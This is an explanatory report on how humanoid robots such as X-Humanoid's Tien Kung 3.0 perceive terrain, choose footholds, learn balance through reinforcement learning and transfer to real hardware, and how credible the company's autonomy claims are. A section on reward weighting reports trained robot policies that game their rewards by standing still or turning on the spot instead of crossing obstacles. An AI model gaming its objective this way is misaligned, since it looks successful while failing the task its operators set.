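Depth cameras like those on Tien Kung 2.0 compare two views of a scene and store a distance for every pixel. A lidar measures distance with laser light and can cover all directions around the robot, while a depth camera gives a denser picture of a smaller area, usually the ground just ahead. *Distillation-PPO* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a Tien Kung with both, plus an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation.

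A two-view camera's depth error grows with the square of the distance. If the lenses are 10 centimetres apart, the focal length is 600 pixels and the software matches points to within a tenth of a pixel, the error is about 2 millimetres at 1 metre and 15 millimetres at 3 metres. Surfaces at a shallow angle to the camera give noisier readings. Sharp edges often give no reading, even though the robot most needs to know where the edges are.

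The robot's own legs also block part of the view. Sun, Han and colleagues (2025), in *DPL*, measured the effect on Tien Kung Ultra. They trained a network to reconstruct ground heights from a single depth camera, using simulated images with realistic faults added. On the real robot, the reconstructed heights were off by 3.25 centimetres on average. When the researchers left the robot's body out of the simulated images, the error rose to about 10 centimetres because the network hadn't learned to ignore the legs.

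Sensor placement is a compromise. Chest sensors have a steady view of the ground, but a box in the robot's arms can block it, as Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Humanoid Occupancy*. A robot carrying material for the flood-dam task in April would have faced the same problem. Cui, Wang and colleagues put six ordinary cameras and a lidar on Tien Kung's head, and added a depth camera that can turn and tilt.

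### Estimating the robot's own position

All these distances are measured from a sensor that sways and tips with every step. To combine measurements from different moments, the software has to estimate how the sensor moved between them. This is called self-localisation, and the running estimate of movement is called odometry.

An inertial sensor alone is not enough, because small errors in acceleration build up quickly. A constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the position off by 2.5 centimetres after one second and by 2.5 metres after ten. Zhang and colleagues therefore used lidar-inertial odometry, which also compares each lidar scan with earlier ones and finds the movement that makes the surfaces line up. This makes drift much slower but does not stop it, because every match has a small error. A one-degree error in the estimated tilt also causes an error of 2.6 centimetres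 in the height of a point 1.5 metres ahead.

*BeamDojo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of such errors on a Unitree G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall. A version of the system that used odometry to correct the robot's heading crossed a row of stepping stones in one of five attempts. A version without these corrections, which had learned to keep straight from the shape of the terrain, succeeded in four of five. The researchers blamed the first version's failures on noisy odometry and the need to set the starting direction precisely by hand.

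### Building a height map

A height map, or elevation map, divides the ground into square cells and stores one height for each. Zhang and colleagues updated each cell with a Kalman filter, a weighted average that gives more weight to the less uncertain value. If the stored height is *h* with uncertainty *σ*ₘ, and a new measurement is *p* with uncertainty *σ*ₚ, the new height is:

*h*ₙₑw = (*σ*ₚ² *h* + *σ*ₘ² *p*) / (*σ*ₘ² + *σ*ₚ²)

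Suppose the map has a stair at 15 centimetres, give or take 1, and a new measurement puts it at 18, give or take 2. The updated height is 15.6 centimetres, give or take 0.9. This averaging reduces random noise but does not remove a position error, which shifts a whole batch of measurements in the same direction. It also makes the map slow to update when the ground really moves.

Processing the data also takes time. Sun and colleagues compared their camera system with a lidar-based map, which received new data 20 times a second and took about another 30 milliseconds to process it. A robot walking at 1 metre per second moves 3 centimetres in 30 milliseconds. Unless the software corrects for this, the edge of a gap is 3 centimetres closer than it appears on the map.

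The map also has empty cells where the sensors cannot see, such as the bottom of a gap, which is usually hidden until the robot is almost above it. *T-GMP* (2026), a paper on natural-looking humanoid walking, describes filling each empty cell with the lowest height in the surrounding five-by-five block of cells. This is cautious if part of the hole is visible, but if only the rim is visible, the filled cells get the rim's height and the gap can partly disappear from the map. Sun and colleagues' network instead estimates the hidden part from the simulated gaps it was trained on. They showed that it could reconstruct the bottom of a gap the camera could not see, although its estimates are less reliable for gaps unlike those in training.

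A height map also stores only one height per cell, so it cannot represent a bar with free space underneath. On such a map, the low barriers in the April contest would appear as walls or not at all. An occupancy grid avoids this by dividing space into small cubes and recording which ones contain something. Cui and colleagues built one for Tien Kung that also labels the kind of object in each cube. They wrote that foot placement requires decimetre-level accuracy, but a decimetre is about the full width of a robot's foot. That accuracy may be enough to find a way through a door, but not to place a foot on a narrow bridge.

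### Choosing a foothold

Walking robots usually plan at two scales. A route planner looks for a way to the goal around walls and large obstacles, and a footstep planner chooses the next few footholds along that route. A simple footstep planner first marks which cells of the height map are safe.

In this example, the robot's feet are 10 centimetres wide, and it walks on a wooden beam of the same width, 40 centimetres above the ground. The beam is divided into cells 2 centimetres across. Halfway along the section in the table, the next board sits 1 centimetre higher. A cell is unsafe if its slope is more than 20 degrees, or if its centre is less than 5 centimetres from the edge of the beam, because a foot centred there would stick out. The slope is the height difference from the cell in front or behind, divided by 2 centimetres. For simplicity, the example ignores the length of the foot.

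The columns show how far each cell's centre is from the beam's left edge, and the entries show the height in centimetres and why a cell is unsafe.

| Row | Left of beam | 1 cm | 3 cm | 5 cm | 7 cm | 9 cm | Right of beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −40 | 1, edge | 1, edge | **1, safe** | 1, edge | 1, edge | −40 |
| 3 | −40 | 1, both | 1, both | 1, slope | 1, both | 1, both | −40 |
| 2 | −40 | 0, both | 0, both | 0, slope | 0, both | 0, both | −40 |
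| 1 | −40 | 0, edge | 0, edge | **0, safe** | 0, edge | 0, edge | −40 |

The step between rows 2 and 3 has a slope of 27 degrees, so both rows are unsafe. Only two of the beam's 20 cells are left. A foot centred on either has its full width on the wood, and the robot can shift its point of support by up to 5 centimetres to each side.

If the robot's position estimate is off by 3 centimetres sideways, the map looks the same, with the same two safe cells, but the foot lands 3 centimetres too far left. The foot's centre is then only 2 centimetres from the left edge, and 3 centimetres of the sole hang over the drop. A heading error of 1.7 degrees over the last metre is enough to cause this.

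The robot does not necessarily fall at once, because the middle of its foot is still on the beam. But suppose its centre of mass is above the middle of the foot and drifting left at *v* = 10 centimetres per second. With the centre of mass at a height of *z* = 0.9 metres, the robot can stop the drift only by shifting its point of support to the left by at least:

*v*√(*z*/*g*) = 0.10 × √(0.9/9.81) ≈ 0.03 metres

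A correctly placed foot allows 5 centimetres, enough for the robot to recover, but the misplaced foot allows only 2. The robot keeps tipping and has nothing to its left to step on, so it falls unless it can make up the difference by swinging its arms and upper body.

A planner can protect the robot by placing its steps farther from edges. *Perceptive Variable-Timing Footstep Planning for Humanoid Locomotion on Disconnected Footholds* (Xiang, Pant and Hereid, 2026) shrinks each safe region by a margin that grows with the uncertainty of the measured heights. These margins leave less room to step. With an extra 3 centimetres on each side, the beam would have to be at least 16 centimetres wide to have any safe cells, and a planner that followed the rule would refuse to cross a narrower one.

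### Layered and end-to-end designs

In a **layered system**, a planner chooses the footholds and a separate controller moves the joints to reach them. Xiang and colleagues built one for Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics. Its planner chooses a safe region, the exact spot within it and the duration of the step in a single calculation, and repeats this during the step in case the robot has been pushed off course. Each calculation took 11.4 milliseconds on average in simulation and 4.0 milliseconds in tests on the real robot, which walked over separate plates.

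Engineers can inspect each stage of a layered system, so after a fall they can check whether the map was wrong, the planner chose badly or the controller missed the target. They can also impose fixed rules, such as a minimum distance from edges. But the controller depends on the output of the earlier stages. In the beam example above, even a perfect controller would have put the foot in the wrong place. Dai, Compton and colleagues (2026), in *Walk the PLANC*, argue that this dependence is the main weakness of such systems, because even small errors in odometry or in separating the ground into surfaces can give the planner false limits.

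In an **end-to-end system**, one neural network turns raw sensor data into joint commands. The network learns where to step by trial and error in simulation, so nobody has to define what counts as a safe cell. If the training includes sensor noise and delays, the network can learn to handle them. A camera also shows where the beam is relative to the robot's body, so the network does not need the robot's exact position on the course.

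Such a network is difficult to train because a single misstep ends the attempt, leaving few successful crossings to learn from. When Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary network directly on stepping stones, it learned to stand still. A trained network is also hard to inspect, because it contains no list of footholds that an engineer could check after a fall and no fixed rule that keeps the feet away from edges.

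An "end-to-end" system usually includes more than a single network. *Architecture Is All You Need* (2025) notes that humanoid systems first compress images or height maps into a smaller set of numbers rather than turning them directly into motor torques. The network typically outputs target joint angles, and a simple, fast controller supplies the torques. A person or another program must also give the network a direction and a speed.

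Many recent systems combine the two designs. Dai and colleagues used a footstep planner only during training, to show the network when and where to step. Sun and colleagues kept a height map, but had one network reconstruct it and another walk with it. They then continued training the walking network on the imperfect reconstructed maps instead of perfect ones. This reduced stumbles on a real flight of ten steps from eight to four.

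### How well do these systems work?

Two groups both tested their systems on real obstacles with the small Unitree G1 robot. Wang and colleagues gave a trained network a height map from a lidar. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) used one depth camera and no map in *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain*. Several members of the second group work at D-Robotics, X-Humanoid's chip partner.

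| Obstacle | Wang and colleagues: lidar and height map | Liu and colleagues: depth camera, no map |
|---|---|---|
| Stepping stones | 4 of 5 (stones 20 cm wide) | 10 of 10 (25 cm wide) |
| Balance beam | 4 of 5 (20 cm wide) | 9 of 10 (10 cm wide) |
| Gap | 5 of 5 (up to 50 cm) | 9 of 10 (80 cm) |
| Stairs, 15 cm per step | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The camera system did better on a narrower beam and about as well on a wider gap. This does not prove that a robot is better off without a map, because the two systems were also trained differently and are more than a year and a half apart. The numbers of trials are also small, so Liu and colleagues' 37 successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 80% and 97%. Even at the rates they observed, a robot would have only a 73% chance of crossing one obstacle of each kind in a row.

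Wang and colleagues also found that training with a faulty map helped. In simulation, they shifted heights up and down, rotated the map, made some stones look larger than they were and sometimes repeated an old map to imitate delays. The robot trained this way succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts across stones, beams, gaps and a row of separate crosswise beams. Without the faulty maps in training, it succeeded in only five of 20 and failed all five attempts at the beam. Its steps were still less accurate at higher speed. When commanded to cross the stones at 1.5 metres per second, it placed about 31% of its sole area off the stones, compared with 12% at 1 metre per second.

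Liu and colleagues' system relies on a world model that predicts the next camera and joint readings for a given movement. During a crossing, the walking network receives the world model's memory but does not run its predictions forward. In simulation, an otherwise similar network without a world model never crossed a gap, a row of stones or a beam. The camera points ahead, so the robot steps on ground that the camera saw a moment earlier. Without a map of that ground, memory is probably essential.

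Researchers still disagree about whether maps are necessary. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Global-Local Attention Decomposition for Terrain Encoding in Humanoid Perceptive Locomotion* that robots often still need height maps for sparse footholds, at least in training, because the maps describe the ground precisely. Liu and colleagues tested that group's map-based method in simulation. It succeeded 71.5% of the time on average, compared with 94.8% for their own, and never crossed the narrowest beams, which were 8 to 11 centimetres wide. They suggest that the map's limited resolution blurred the beams' edges. They also tested the map-free method from *CReF* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which rewards the network in training for placing the foot near a spot that can support it. That method averaged 77.6% and never crossed gaps of 1.8 metres or more, so leaving out the map does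 not guarantee success. Liu and colleagues may not have tuned either rival method as carefully as their own.

Some of the highest success rates are evidence of precise stepping but not of perception, because the robot did not have to see in those tests. Dai and colleagues' network crossed the hardest stones of varying height in 97% of simulated attempts, while an ordinary network never did. In the tests on a real G1, an external camera system tracked the robot's position, and the ground heights came from a model of the course that the researchers had made beforehand.

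There is less published evidence for full-size robots. Zhang and colleagues showed Tien Kung on stairs, slopes, a small ditch and a platform nearly as high as its shins, but rated their method only in words such as "good". Sun and colleagues showed Tien Kung Ultra crossing several gaps in a row and stepping on a movable platform that was not part of its training. Neither paper gives a success rate for real obstacles, apart from the count of stumbles on the stairs. None of the real-world tests described here included a swinging obstacle like the April pendulum.

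### How X-Humanoid describes Tien Kung 3.0

In its April release, X-Humanoid credits the win to both designs. One is the layered architecture of Wise KaiWu, in which an upper layer plans and a lower one moves the body. The other is an "end-to-end perception-to-motion model" that learns movements directly from raw sensor data.

Both descriptions can be true if they refer to different layers. The upper layer could choose an obstacle, plan a route to it and output a direction and speed. A single network could then turn camera images, joint readings and that command into movements. Liu and colleagues' network also takes a speed command, so it would be able to follow a route planner too.

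X-Humanoid's third claim is that the robot combined route planning with "local foot placement optimization", which is harder to reconcile with the other claims. If a separate planner chose the footholds, the walking network did not handle everything from raw data to movement. The company may mean that the network learned good foot placement from rewards in training, as in Hao and colleagues' method. Or the system may have contained a learned height map between the camera and the walking network, as in Sun and colleagues' work on Tien Kung Ultra.

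The learned height map is the more likely explanation. X-Humanoid also claims "centimeter-level modeling", which suggests some model of the ground. In August, the company told the China Securities Journal that it had developed a new way to reconstruct height maps for that month's obstacle race. The method uses attention, which lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others, to pick out the information most useful for walking. The company also said it had added a memory for object positions. Sun and colleagues had already used attention to reconstruct height maps the year before, so the company seems to have kept this approach. It is unclear whether the robot in April had either feature.

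X-Humanoid did not publish an error figure for the map or a success rate for any obstacle, and it did not say whether the robot built its map during the run or started with one. "Centimeter-level" could mean an error of 1 centimetre or 5. On the 10-centimetre beam, the smaller error would leave the robot 4 centimetres of room to correct its balance, and the larger would leave none. The company's "millisecond-level response" probably does not cover the whole process from camera image to foot movement. Sun and colleagues' system on Tien Kung Ultra updated its view of the ground 30 times a second, or every 33 milliseconds, with a delay of about 20 milliseconds. Only the controller that moved the joints ran once per millisecond.

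## How does a humanoid learn to keep its balance on obstacles?

Once the software has chosen a foothold, the robot has to stay upright while it moves its foot there. Most current humanoids do this with a policy, a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into movement commands many times a second. Engineers train it mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot tries out movements and those that earn more reward become more likely. Many also use imitation learning, which rewards the robot for moving like a recorded person. X-Humanoid credits both methods for Tien Kung 3.0's balance in April.

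### The capture point

A standing robot behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end. Let *x* be the horizontal position of its centre of mass, *z* the height of the centre of mass and *p* the point of support under the feet. The centre of mass then accelerates away from the point of support:

acceleration = *ω*²(*x* − *p*), where *ω* = √(*g*/*z*)

To stop completely, a robot moving at velocity *v* has to bring its point of support to the capture point:

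*ξ* = *x* + *v*/*ω*

If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres high, *ω* is about 3.3 per second. A push that adds 0.5 metres per second therefore puts the capture point 0.5/3.3 ≈ 0.15 metres ahead of the centre of mass, and the robot has to step there.

That figure holds only at the moment of the push. Together, the two equations imply that the capture point moves away from the point of support at a speed of *ω*(*ξ* − *p*), so the gap doubles about every 0.2 seconds. If the foot takes 0.3 seconds to land and the point of support stays at the middle of the standing foot, the step has to be 41 centimetres long. If the robot immediately presses down with its toes, moving the point of support forwards by 12.5 centimetres, a step of 20 centimetres is enough.

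The robot does not have to step if the capture point stays over its foot. With a foot 25 centimetres long and 10 wide, it can absorb a push that increases its speed by up to 0.41 metres per second forwards, but only 0.17 sideways. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) multiplies this speed by the robot's mass to get the largest push it can withstand. For a 62-kilogram robot, that is about 260 newtons for a tenth of a second from behind, and about 100 from the side. A harder push forces it to step, which a beam or a row of posts may not allow.

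In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), Poddar, McCrory and colleagues used the capture point to train a full-size humanoid, the Unitree H1-2. The robot earned less reward the farther the point moved outside its feet. In simulation, it absorbed pushes of 50 to 100 newtons with its ankles and 100 to 200 newtons with its hips. It took a step at 200 to 300 newtons, and above that it caught itself with its hands. The researchers had not programmed this sequence. A version without the balance rewards never learned to get off the ground, but it also lacked the critic's balance data and the gradual increase in difficulty, so it is unclear which of the three mattered.

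*Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026) describes a similar reward for a robot that dodges fast-moving objects, a problem related to the April pendulum. Once the danger has passed, the robot earns reward for bringing its capture point back to the midpoint between its feet.

The formula assumes that the centre of mass stays at one height and that only the feet touch anything. Jumping a gap changes the height, and leaning on a wall adds another point of contact, which is one reason to train a policy instead of calculating every step.

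### Training in simulation

Reinforcement learning for such robots goes back to 1998, when Morimoto and Doya taught a simulated two-jointed robot to stand up, according to *A Survey* (2025). *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (Fu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which two X-Humanoid researchers helped write, describes in detail how the team used reinforcement learning to train Tien Kung 2.0 Pro to walk with boxes. They simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card, and each copy repeated the following steps.

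The policy receives 114 numbers, including the angle and speed of each joint, the direction of gravity, the body's rotation, the previous action and a command for speed, turning and body height. The robot can't directly measure its own speed, so a second network estimates it from recent sensor readings.

**Action.** The policy outputs 12 target angles, one for each leg joint. A simple controller turns each target *q\** into a torque *τ*, using the joint's current angle *q* and speed *q̇*:

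*τ* = *k*ₚ(*q\** − *q*) − *k*d *q̇*

The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards the target, and the second like a damper that slows it down. If *k*ₚ is 300 newton metres per radian and the knee has to hold 120 newton metres in a crouch, the knee comes to rest 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees, short of its target. The policy therefore has to learn to set targets beyond the angle it needs. The same springiness lets the joint give a little when a foot hits the ground earlier than expected.

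Fu, Zhong and colleagues used 24 reward terms. The robot earned points for following the command, staying upright and lifting its feet in a regular rhythm. It lost points for slipping, catching a foot on an edge, landing hard, moving jerkily, using high torque and bumping into itself.

**Update.** A network called the critic estimates how much reward the robot can expect from its current state. The advantage *A* of an action is how much better or worse the result was than this estimate. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. If *r* is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of:

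min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*)

The clip function keeps *r* between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further brings no extra gain in that update, so a few lucky steps cannot undo a gait that already works. The critic is needed only in training, so it can use exact values from the simulator that a real robot cannot measure.

*ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which also has X-Humanoid co-authors, applied the same algorithm to Tien Kung 3.0 itself. One of its training runs had 20,000 updates and about two billion steps of 0.02 seconds each. One real robot would have to move continuously for about 15 months to collect as much experience.

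### When standing still pays

The weights of the reward terms determine what the robot learns. One term in *ReLoco* gives up to 1.2 points a second for matching the commanded speed, and shrinks with the speed error *e* as exp(−4*e*²). Another deducts 0.05 points a second for each radian by which the joints differ, in total, from their normal standing pose.

Suppose a robot is commanded to walk at 1 metre per second. It reaches 0.9 metres per second, and its 23 joints are on average 7.5 degrees away from the standing pose, or 3 radians in total. The table compares this robot with one that does not move, first with the original posture penalty and then with one ten times as large.

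| Points per second | Walking | Standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| Posture penalty, weight 0.05 | −0.15 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.02** |
| Posture penalty, weight 0.5 | −1.50 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−0.35** | **0.02** |

With the larger penalty, the best policy is to ignore the command and stand still. The change happens at a weight of about 0.38.

Sensible weights can have the same result early in training. Suppose walking earns about 1 point per second, and a fall subtracts 4 points and ends the attempt. A beginner that walks for two seconds and then falls finishes with about −2 points, while one that never moves finishes slightly above zero. Walking scores better only once the robot can stay up for more than four seconds. This is probably part of why the ordinary network that Dai and colleagues trained on stepping stones learned to stand still.

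Fu, Hu and colleagues countered the problem with a very large penalty, weighted at −100, for keeping both feet on the ground for more than half a second at low speeds. The penalty does not apply when the robot is commanded to stand.

Robots can also earn reward without doing the task. In *Hiking in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe robots that turn on the spot when trained with random speed commands, because they can follow a turning command without crossing the obstacle. The researchers instead commanded the robot to go to flat, reachable places beyond the obstacles. In simulation, this raised the success rate for climbing onto a platform from 12% to 100%.

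### Learning from human motion

Rewards for speed and posture do not specify how the robot should walk, so they can produce strange gaits. A common remedy is an adversarial motion prior, which trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish short clips of recorded motion from clips of the simulated robot. The robot receives a style reward when its movements resemble the recordings.

In *ReLoco*, a clip lasts ten frames, or 0.2 seconds. The discriminator is trained to give a score *D* of 1 to recordings and −1 to the robot's motion. The style reward is proportional to 1 − (*D* − 1)²/4, so the robot gets the full reward for a score of 1, three quarters for 0 and nothing for −1. Style and task each make up half of the total reward whenever the robot is moving or getting up. The robot does not have to follow any one recording frame by frame, so it can still change its next step after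 a push.

Recordings of human motion need correcting before a robot can use them. When Fu, Hu and colleagues transferred 43 human motions to Tien Kung 3.0's proportions, parts of the body sank into the ground 29% of the time on average, and limbs passed through each other 13% of the time. They then had a simulated robot follow each motion as closely as physics allowed, and used its movements as the new recording. Both error rates fell below 1%. A policy trained on the corrected motions got up from about 95% of falls, compared with 85% for one trained on the originals, although the researchers trained only one policy on each set.

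The recordings affect what the robot can do as well as how it looks. The simulated Tien Kung 3.0 succeeded in 96.8% of its attempts to get up with them but failed all 1,250 without them, although it followed speed commands more accurately without them. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, a policy without human-like reference motions never climbed the stairs, while the full version always did.

Guo Yijie of X-Humanoid gave a similar account in August 2026, telling Zhang and Chen that his team trains its robots with human motion data so they can adapt their posture to their surroundings and recover from disturbances. Guo leads the development of Tien Kung Ultra and Tien Kung Omni, so he may not have been describing version 3.0.

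X-Humanoid's public training code, TienKung-Lab, also combines a motion prior with rewards for a regular gait, according to UBTECH's *Gait Training and Deployment Guide*. A regular gait can be a handicap on obstacles. A robot walking at 1 metre per second and taking a step every 0.4 seconds has to make each step 40 centimetres long, even if that puts its foot on an edge. In their work on an earlier Tien Kung, Zhang and colleagues warned that this conflict may lead the policy to step on an edge it has detected.

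### From simulation to the real robot

A policy can learn to exploit details that the simulator gets wrong, and then perform worse on a physical robot. Engineers call this loss the sim-to-real gap. To narrow it, they vary the simulated physics at random, so that a single policy has to work under many conditions. Fu, Zhong and colleagues used these ranges, among others, for a robot that weighs 74 kilograms:

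| Property | Range |
|---|---|
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Change in body mass | −5 to +10 kg |
| Motor torque, compared with the command | 80% to 120% |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 10 to 50 ms |
| Delay in sensor readings | 10 to 50 ms |
| Sudden change in speed from a push | up to 0.5 m/s in each direction |

Delays matter because the capture point keeps moving during them. If each delay lasts 50 milliseconds, the capture point's distance from the point of support grows by 39% before the robot can respond.

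Too much variation can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues found that a robot trained with very noisy height maps stops relying on them and feels its way with its feet, while one trained with too little noise may fail in the real world. They first trained a "teacher" policy on perfect maps, then trained a "student" policy on noisy ones, giving equal weight to copying the teacher and earning reward.

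Zhu and colleagues' tests on a real Unitree G1 show that simulated results can be misleading. In simulation, robots tend to take short steps and put their feet on the nearest edge, because this saves energy and the edge holds. The researchers added a penalty for placing part of the sole over an edge, and compared the resulting policy with one trained without the penalty.

| Obstacle | Simulation, no edge penalty | Real robot, no edge penalty | Real robot, with edge penalty |
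|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | 99.8% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 99.9% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

At the gap, a policy that succeeded almost 100% of the time in simulation succeeded in three out of ten attempts on the real robot. Both policies nearly always succeeded in simulation, so those tests showed little difference between them. A person also set the real robot's speed and direction by remote control, and the robot had to stop before switching between its specialised policies for stairs, platforms and running.

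More recent results are better. *STEP* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a Noetix E1 humanoid with a depth camera 20 times on each of five tasks. The robot succeeded every time on 20-centimetre stairs, a 40-centimetre platform and stepping stones, and when walking backwards up and down stairs it could not see. It crossed a 70-centimetre gap in 18 of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate on the gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 97%, so gaps may still be a serious weakness.

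Lyu and colleagues also froze the camera image in simulation. The robot still climbed stairs every time, probably because it could feel each step and adjust, but it failed every attempt at gaps and stepping stones. A robot that steps into a gap makes no contact that would help it correct itself.

The sim-to-real gap also depends on the machine. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) reports tests of one method on seven humanoids. Two full-size robots lost more accuracy than the small Unitree G1. The researchers attribute this to the larger robots' higher gear ratios and more play in their joints. But two other small robots also did badly, so size alone does not explain the difference. X-Humanoid lists a "reduced sim-to-real gap" among Tien Kung 3.0's advantages for developers but gives no figure.

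UBTECH's instructions for Tien Kung robots include testing a new policy in a second simulator before running it on the hardware. For the first real test, the robot must hang from a safety rope, and a second person must be ready to press the emergency stop.

### Recovering from pushes and falls

To learn recovery, a robot has to lose its balance often in training. Fu, Hu and colleagues pushed the simulated Tien Kung 3.0 every 15 to 20 seconds, changing its forward speed by up to 5 metres per second. The largest pushes moved the capture point, where the robot would have to step to come to a stop, about 1.5 metres away. That is too far for a single step, so the robot had to practise falling and getting up as well as staying upright. Half of the simulated robots also started in a position from a recording of someone getting up.

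At first, standing up is too difficult for the robot to discover by chance. The researchers therefore pulled the fallen robot upwards by the head with a simulated force of 400 newtons, more than half its weight, and reduced the force once the robot succeeded in over 80% of attempts. Trained this way, the robot could get up unaided after about 1,900 updates. Without the help, its success rate did not pass 80% until about update 16,900.

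They then kicked the real robot, which weighed 64.5 kilograms.

| Result of the kick | While standing | While walking | While running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed up | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Fell and recovered | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| Protection system stopped the trial | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| **All kicks** | **47** | **10** | **11** |

The robot took 2.6 seconds on average to get up. Fu, Hu and colleagues report a recovery in every trial where the policy stayed in control, but that excludes nine protective stops. Such a stop could end a run on an obstacle course. If those stops count as failures, the robot kept going after 59 of 68 kicks, or 87%. The researchers did not measure the force of the kicks.

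Poddar and colleagues had a similar problem with the H1-2. The real robot stood up in all ten trials, but in three its joints then began to vibrate and the team stepped in for safety.

Getting up after a fall is harder when something is in the way. *ROOF* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree G1 to get up from under furniture and other objects by crawling clear or tipping them aside. The robot succeeded in 95 of 150 real-world attempts (63%). A robot that fell under one of the low barriers in April would have faced this kind of problem, which *ReLoco* does not test.

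### X-Humanoid's claims about motion control

In its April release, X-Humanoid wrote that Tien Kung 3.0 has an "integrated stand-walk-run control framework" with strong resistance to disturbances and the ability to recover its posture. *ReLoco* makes this claim credible for the robot in general. Using a single policy, the robot stood, walked and began to run at a commanded speed of about 1.6 metres per second. On a treadmill it reached 9.3 kilometres per hour, well above the maximum of 6 listed by Humanoid.Guide. Outdoors, it walked and ran under random commands for a total of about ten minutes without falling.

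But *ReLoco* appeared in November, seven months after the contest, and its policy uses no camera. It could not have judged a gap or a row of posts, so the robot in April must have used a different policy or added something to this one. A "framework" could also consist of several policies that share software. TienKung-Lab offers walking and running as separate training tasks, and Zhu and colleagues trained the two separately because training them together produced fast walking with long strides rather than a natural run.

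X-Humanoid's other claim is about balance while the robot is touching or pushing something. In April the company described its team as "among the first in the industry". The Beijing Municipal Government had made a stronger claim at the robot's launch, reporting it as a first.

Such contact makes balance harder to calculate. Poddar and colleagues' balance measure, for example, assumes that all points of contact lie in one plane, which is not true when a robot has both feet on the floor and a hand on a wall.

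The published evidence on Tien Kung robots covers only part of this ability. In *ReLoco*, version 3.0 pushed against the ground with its arms to get up. In a study by Fu, Zhong and colleagues, version 2.0 Pro squatted, lifted five-kilogram boxes and carried them through a replica factory. Its learned policy moved only the legs and compensated for the movements of the arms, which a separate program controlled. The researchers did not report how many attempts they made or how many failed. Neither paper tests a robot pushing a heavy object until the object gives way, as the barrier task in April may have required.

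## Was the run fully autonomous, and how good is the evidence?

X-Humanoid wrote that Tien Kung 3.0 operated "with no human intervention, no remote control, and no preset scripts". Probably nobody steered the robot during its run. It is much less certain that the robot had to work out the course for itself, because the company did not say whether the robot had a map of the arena beforehand.

### What "autonomous" can mean

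People can help a robot in several ways without steering it. On an obstacle course, "autonomous" can mean any or all of the following:

- No joystick: nobody sends movement commands during the run.
- No operator-set route: nobody stores the path or the order of the obstacles in advance.
- No prior map: the robot starts without a record of where the obstacles are or how high they are.
- No human start command: the robot recognises the start signal itself.
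- No help after a fall: nobody lifts the robot, turns it round or restarts its software.

A prior map helps a great deal. The robot can locate itself to within centimetres by matching its lidar scans to the map, and its team can mark good footholds on it before the contest. The robot still has to balance, but it doesn't have to recognise a gap or a beam from a few noisy camera images.

A start command usually matters little, but the pendulum is an exception. In the earlier example, the path opened every 1.2 seconds and a robot walking at 1 metre per second had about 0.1 seconds to spare each time, so if it set off at a random moment, it would get past untouched about one time in 12. A person who watched the weight and pressed "start" at the right moment would have solved the timing problem for the robot. It is not known whether teams in April could stop a robot in front of an obstacle and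 start it again.

An operator can also choose the type of movement. Some robots have separate policies for stairs, platforms and flat ground. If the operator switches between them at each obstacle, the robot steers itself, but the operator recognises the obstacles.

Taken literally, X-Humanoid's "no human intervention" excludes all human help during the run, including switching the robot's policy or helping it up after a fall. "No preset scripts" excludes only stored sequences of movements, such as six steps forward and then a crouch. A robot with a map and a stored route could still run without a script by choosing each step from its sensor readings. X-Humanoid wrote that other robots needed preset routes, which implies that Tien Kung 3.0 had none, but it did not mention maps.

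### From a radio beacon to a stored map

X-Humanoid's robots have used at least three kinds of guidance in races since 2025. When Tien Kung Ultra won the half-marathon in April 2025, it used "UWB semi-autonomous navigation", according to China Daily's *E-Town robots debut at 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games* (2025). Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio sends very short pulses. By timing them precisely, a receiver can measure its distance from a beacon, and with several antennas it can also find the direction.

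A robot can follow such a beacon without a joystick and without recognising the road, but whoever carries the beacon chooses the route. China Daily did not report who carried it or where, but a photograph in the Beijing government's *Beijing E-Town Half-Marathon and Humanoid Robots Half-Marathon* shows engineers running alongside the robot.

Four months later, at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, Tien Kung Ultra ran without a beacon. Xu Zhiyuan, an algorithm engineer at X-Humanoid, told wifizs.cn (2025) that the robot had to recognise the lane lines and cope with disturbances on the track. In the relay, it also had to be able to avoid obstacles ahead. This kind of line following steers the robot back whenever it drifts towards the edge of its lane. It removes the need for a human guide but depends on clear markings, and many robots at those Games strayed from their lanes.

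Xu also called Tien Kung Ultra the only robot in the running events with fully autonomous navigation. But Beijing News' *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026) reports that most of the fully autonomous robots at the 2025 Games followed lines by camera, which implies that there were several. X-Humanoid may have used a stricter definition, but its claim of "only" needs checking here, as it does in the April release.

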